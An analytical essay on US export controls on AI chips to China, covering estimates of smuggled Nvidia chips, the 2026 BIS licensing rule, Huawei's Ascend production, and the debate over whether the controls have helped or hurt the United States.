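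Megaspeed says that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has called the smuggling claims "debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). But Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, as the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on November 16. The statement also confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. A week later, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited only a "significant risk" of diversion, and Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct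 a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible census could account for the missing 50,000 processors.

The quantities in smaller cases are sometimes better established. A plea deal in a case involving a company called Hao Global supports the figure of 1,776 H100s reaching China. In Singapore, Li Ming, a Chinese national, faces fraud charges in a case that may involve about 5,600 H100s. The US Departments of Commerce and Justice count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

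### From known cases to a total

Known cases leave out undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimated total smuggling twice, once from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from chips on sale in China. Almost every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

For the first, Epoch AI listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which come to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up nine-tenths of that. It then allowed for exaggeration. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, that Megaspeed diverted anywhere from zero to 50,000 chips, and that reports in general were about 80 percent accurate. With the middle of each range, that leaves roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. The last step is to divide by the detection rate, meaning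 the share of smuggled chips that ever shows up in a known case:

total smuggled = smuggled chips in known cases ÷ detection rate

Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that appear in known cases. If known cases contain 100,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 10 percent implies a total of 1 million, while a rate of 80 percent implies 125,000. Epoch AI used that range, with a central guess of 25 percent. At that rate, 150,000 chips in known cases would imply a total of 600,000. The full simulation, which drew every uncertain input at random many times, gave a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

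Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI drew partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), reasoning that catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier shipments. That is sensible, but dividing by a single rate assumes that big and small schemes are equally likely to be detected. A scheme worth billions of dollars involves more people and leaves more records than one worth a few million. If the authorities catch most of the largest schemes, the method overstates the total, because at 25 percent it adds three times the value of the Supermicro case for undetected smuggling. However, BIS put a hold on shipments to the alleged Supermicro intermediary long before the case became public, and it may be investigating other large schemes.

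The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI allowed for 38 to 150, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each would give 120,000 chips for the year, before adding chips for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Through 2025, the method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

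Epoch AI combined the two estimates and arrived at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It gave the diversion estimate more weight, but both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging them raises the median. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute, and the top of the range would be more than half.

Two other estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk counted each of those chips as one H100 and added its own simulation for 2025. The table gives H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses. CNAS's figure in the table is below 140,000 because its estimate included older A100s.

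| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Total through 2025 | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.35 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates for 2025 differ mostly because Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which is more than twice as fast as the H100. The broad agreement between the estimates is only limited support for them, because they share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on CNAS's method. A single case can also change the estimates considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro indictment appeared.

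Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate is nearly twice the compute that China bought legally as A800s and H800s. Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun only after BIS banned those two models in October 2023, and it grew in 2025, when Washington halted sales of the H20 for three months. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China in that period. The volume of smuggling is therefore mainly evidence about the later, tighter rules. Those rules probably did limit supply, since Chinese buyers would hardly pay large markups if they could get enough chips in other ways. One dealer sold chips with a list price of about $50 million for $103 million, and another charged $230 million for $180 million worth.

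### Licenses for five countries

Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent could generally buy advanced chips without a US license. An interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on November 19, requires a license for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS can add more countries, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

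The requirement lets officials examine a buyer before the chips leave. They could not do this in the Supermicro case because the alleged intermediary needed only to convince the manufacturer. But a license application still depends on what the buyer says about itself, and the defendants in that case allegedly forged this kind of paperwork. Inspections after delivery can fail if an inspector counts boxes without switching on the servers. Smugglers may also move to a country outside the five, and BIS would then have to notice and respond.

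The Commerce Department has sometimes been slow to respond. It began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not add the company to the Entity List until November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes part of the delay to prosecutors, who asked Commerce to pause its inquiry. The Commerce and Justice Departments deny that the investigation stalled.

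Listing a company also does little good if its owners can buy through another one. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended the rule that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. In the meantime BIS has to find and list such subsidiaries one at a time, as it did with Megaspeed's affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand.

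## Whether Chinese AI developers are short of compute

China still makes few AI chips compared with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. The gap in compute is much wider, because the average Nvidia chip does about seven times as much arithmetic. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

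Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and less than a sixth as fast as Nvidia's B300. But it probably costs half as much as a B300, and one version may match the B300 on memory speed per dollar. Huawei also connects 384 chips in a single high-speed system, while Nvidia's comparable rack holds 72. However, Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so developers probably get less out of an Ascend than its rated speed.

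### Huawei's chips by source of memory

Huawei could make more chips if it had more memory. Epoch AI built up its figure of 1.5 million from the memory available for each version:

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-stacked memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left over from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
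| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips is close to that, but it assumes 96 GB of memory per chip, while the 910C has 128 GB.

SemiAnalysis's forecast for Huawei's total, which it expected to fall to roughly 300,000, was much less accurate. One reason is that the foreign HBM seems to have lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected. At eight stacks each, 430,000 910Cs need 3.4 million stacks, which would account for most of the 4 or 5 million stacks that Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 left unexplained. The other reason is that Huawei designed a chip that doesn't use HBM.

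That chip, the 950PR, makes up half of Huawei's output by number, but it is less useful than that share implies because it reads its memory at half the speed of the 910C. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, because prefill involves a lot of arithmetic for each byte read. It is less suited to writing the answer, which requires reading the model's parameters from memory again and again. Chips with Chinese HBM do both jobs better but add only about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of Nvidia's output.

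The total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. But Epoch AI took the largest item in that total, the 750,000 950PRs, from another press report of Huawei's plans, so the match is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be.

Chinese developers also have foreign chips, many of them smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China.

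A 10 percent share does not show how much the controls took away, because Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones anyway. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Allen (2025) said that without the Biden administration's chip controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips would possibly, "perhaps even likely", have been built in China, but he gave no calculation. He also noted that five American companies were expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026. A Chinese company would have needed money on that scale as well as permission to buy the chips.

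### What the developers say

Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Hangzhou AI developer DeepSeek, made the best-known complaint. In July 2024 he told the Chinese news site 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund, so he could dismiss money as a concern more easily than most founders.

Allen also cites Liang as saying that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, and attributes this to using H800s instead of H100s. But in the interview, Liang attributed a factor of two to weaker model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. His remark is therefore evidence that Chinese developers were behind in technique in 2024, which would have made any chip shortage more harmful, but it doesn't measure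 the effect of the controls.

Two Tencent executives gave different accounts of chip supply in May 2025. Wang Qi, a vice-president of its cloud unit, called the limited supply of graphics cards and computing resources the "most severe problem" and expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the United States in AI adoption, at least in the short term. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, assured investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train a few more generations of models. They could both be right, because Wang was talking about adoption. A developer can train successive models on the same chips, but it needs more chips as more people use the models.

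In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, drew a similar distinction at a conference in Beijing. He said OpenAI could put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, while his own team was stretched thin and used most of its compute to meet existing demand.

By November 2026 Lau was more pessimistic. On an earnings call on November 18, two days after BIS issued its new rule on rented compute, he said Tencent faced limits on both renting compute and building its own. He said training would inevitably suffer and the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model might take longer, according to *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026), a report by the technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体). He added that Tencent was using its compute more efficiently every year and that Chinese chips would gradually take over some of the work of running models.

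Other companies showed signs of strain in the same month. DeepSeek's users began hitting limits on its chat service on November 15, and model releases were slowing across the industry, according to *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) from the business outlet Caixin. Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports.

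All these speakers have reasons to exaggerate a shortage of chips. It is a convenient excuse for a model that trails its American rivals, and complaining about the controls may help get them relaxed. Lau's statement in November is harder to dismiss, because he was giving shareholders bad news about his own product. The chat limits are weaker evidence, since a popular service can run short of capacity in any country.

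Tencent's accounts are better evidence than any quotation, though they are mixed. The blogger 卫夕指北 (2026) reports in *小微日活3000万* that Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt in the third quarter of 2026. Its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments. That implies prepayments of about 86 billion yuan (roughly $12 billion), much of it apparently for compute. Spending on this scale suggests that Tencent needed more compute than it had. Yet it was also renting chips out to other companies, which helped its cloud business grow by 35 percent, and management said the new rule was not yet hurting cloud revenue or the running of existing models. The shortage Lau described was mainly of compute for training the next model.

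### Why a shortage might matter little

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that got around the controls through good engineering. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and would have cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which saves a great deal of arithmetic. The links between H800s are slow, so DeepSeek had the chips exchange data while they were calculating instead of stopping to wait.

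The $5.6 million leaves out earlier experiments, research and the purchase of the chips, so developing the model cost DeepSeek more than that. More important here, the H800 calculated as fast as the H100 and was legal to buy until late 2023. V3 is good evidence that the interconnect threshold in the October 2022 controls was a mistake, but much weaker evidence of how a developer would manage without Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, and American developers can apply them to far more chips.

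Chinese developers have also got around the shortage by renting chips abroad. Before November 2026, a Chinese company could use restricted chips in a Malaysian or Singaporean data center over the internet, usually without breaking US rules, because no chip went to China. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chinese developers therefore had more compute than the chips inside China provided.

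Tencent's reaction to the new rule suggests how much renting mattered. Within days of the rule's publication, the company was withdrawing from some compute contracts it had already paid for and warning that its next model would be late. For four years the October 2022 controls had not stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, so the delay is an effect of the 2026 rule. But the earlier controls also contributed, because Tencent would have had less need to rent abroad if it could have bought the same chips for its data centers in China.

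The third argument is that Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four months to 14. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a lag of up to nine months. It listed among the causes the export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

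A lag of seven or nine months is short, but it is a poor measure of the effects of a compute shortage. Following takes less compute than leading, because a developer that distills a rival's model or copies a published method doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments behind it. A country with a tenth of the compute could therefore stay fairly close behind the leaders for years. It would still be able to serve fewer users and run fewer AI agents, which a ranking of each country's best models doesn't measure. There is also no useful baseline from before the controls, because BIS issued them the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

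### Whether the controls built up Huawei

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the controls hurt the United States more than China. He says that Washington gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market by keeping American companies out, and that the revenue pays for better chips that they can later sell abroad. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95 percent to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). He later said that the export policy "has already largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

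Huang kept to this position in written remarks for a House interview on December 1, 2026. He argued that restrictions give Huawei an opening to develop rival products and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". Lawmakers mostly wanted to ask him about smuggling and his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. This account comes from AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press story. During the interview, which lasted nearly 12 hours, Huang mostly answered that he did not recall or did not know, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026).

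Two days later, Huang was more careful in his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), which did not mention Huawei or market share. He wrote that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but also that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

Huang has an obvious financial interest in the Chinese AI market, which he has valued at $50 billion. His market share figures are also weaker evidence about the October 2022 rules than he implies. Nvidia kept selling chips made for the Chinese market after those rules, and its share reached zero only in 2025, the year Washington halted H20 sales. That zero can only refer to legal sales. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, each weaker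 than an H100, so by that estimate smuggled chips added at least 60 percent as much compute as Huawei did.

Huawei does not gain every sale that Nvidia loses, because it already has more demand than it can meet and extra orders do not give it more HBM. For now the controls mostly leave Chinese developers with less compute, while Huawei benefits from secure revenue and from customers who have to adapt to its software. The release of SenseNova Loop-9B by the Chinese company SenseTime in November 2026 is evidence of that second benefit. More than ten Chinese chipmakers had the model running on their chips the same day, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. However, getting a finished model to run is much easier than training a leading one.

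Allen's main reply is that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, because its drive dates from the US action against ZTE in April 2018. A month later Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, said that mobile payments were no use without chips and operating systems. Beijing then ordered government agencies and many state companies to remove foreign technology within three years. In 2019 Huawei launched a 7 nm AI chip, made by TSMC, before Nvidia had one on sale. Allen thinks Huawei was about to profit from Beijing's order when the 2020 rule cut it off from TSMC, and that US controls therefore set Huawei back and helped Nvidia.

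But the ZTE case was also an export-control case, so this reply does not clear export controls in general. Allen accepts that the controls made Beijing and Chinese companies more eager to replace American suppliers. He denies that eagerness alone speeds up progress, and points to solar cells and electric cars, which China came to dominate without US controls pushing it. Those examples show that China can succeed without controls, but not whether controls sped up its progress in chips.

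Allen also asks whether selling China nuclear submarines would make it give up building its own. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Huang's argument rests on software. Developers who write for CUDA find it hard to switch to another platform, and a navy that buys a foreign submarine is not tied to the seller in the same way. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, answered Huang's argument more directly in January 2026. He wrote that Beijing was determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another", and that selling it chips would only give it a boost during the many years this will take.

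Beijing's restrictions on licensed H200s in 2026 support Allen and Amodei's position. If Beijing turns away American chips that it is allowed to buy, lifting the controls would not restore the dependence that Huang wants to preserve. Huang could reply that earlier US controls made Beijing this cautious, and the evidence does not rule that out.

His warning may matter more later in the decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would therefore stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.
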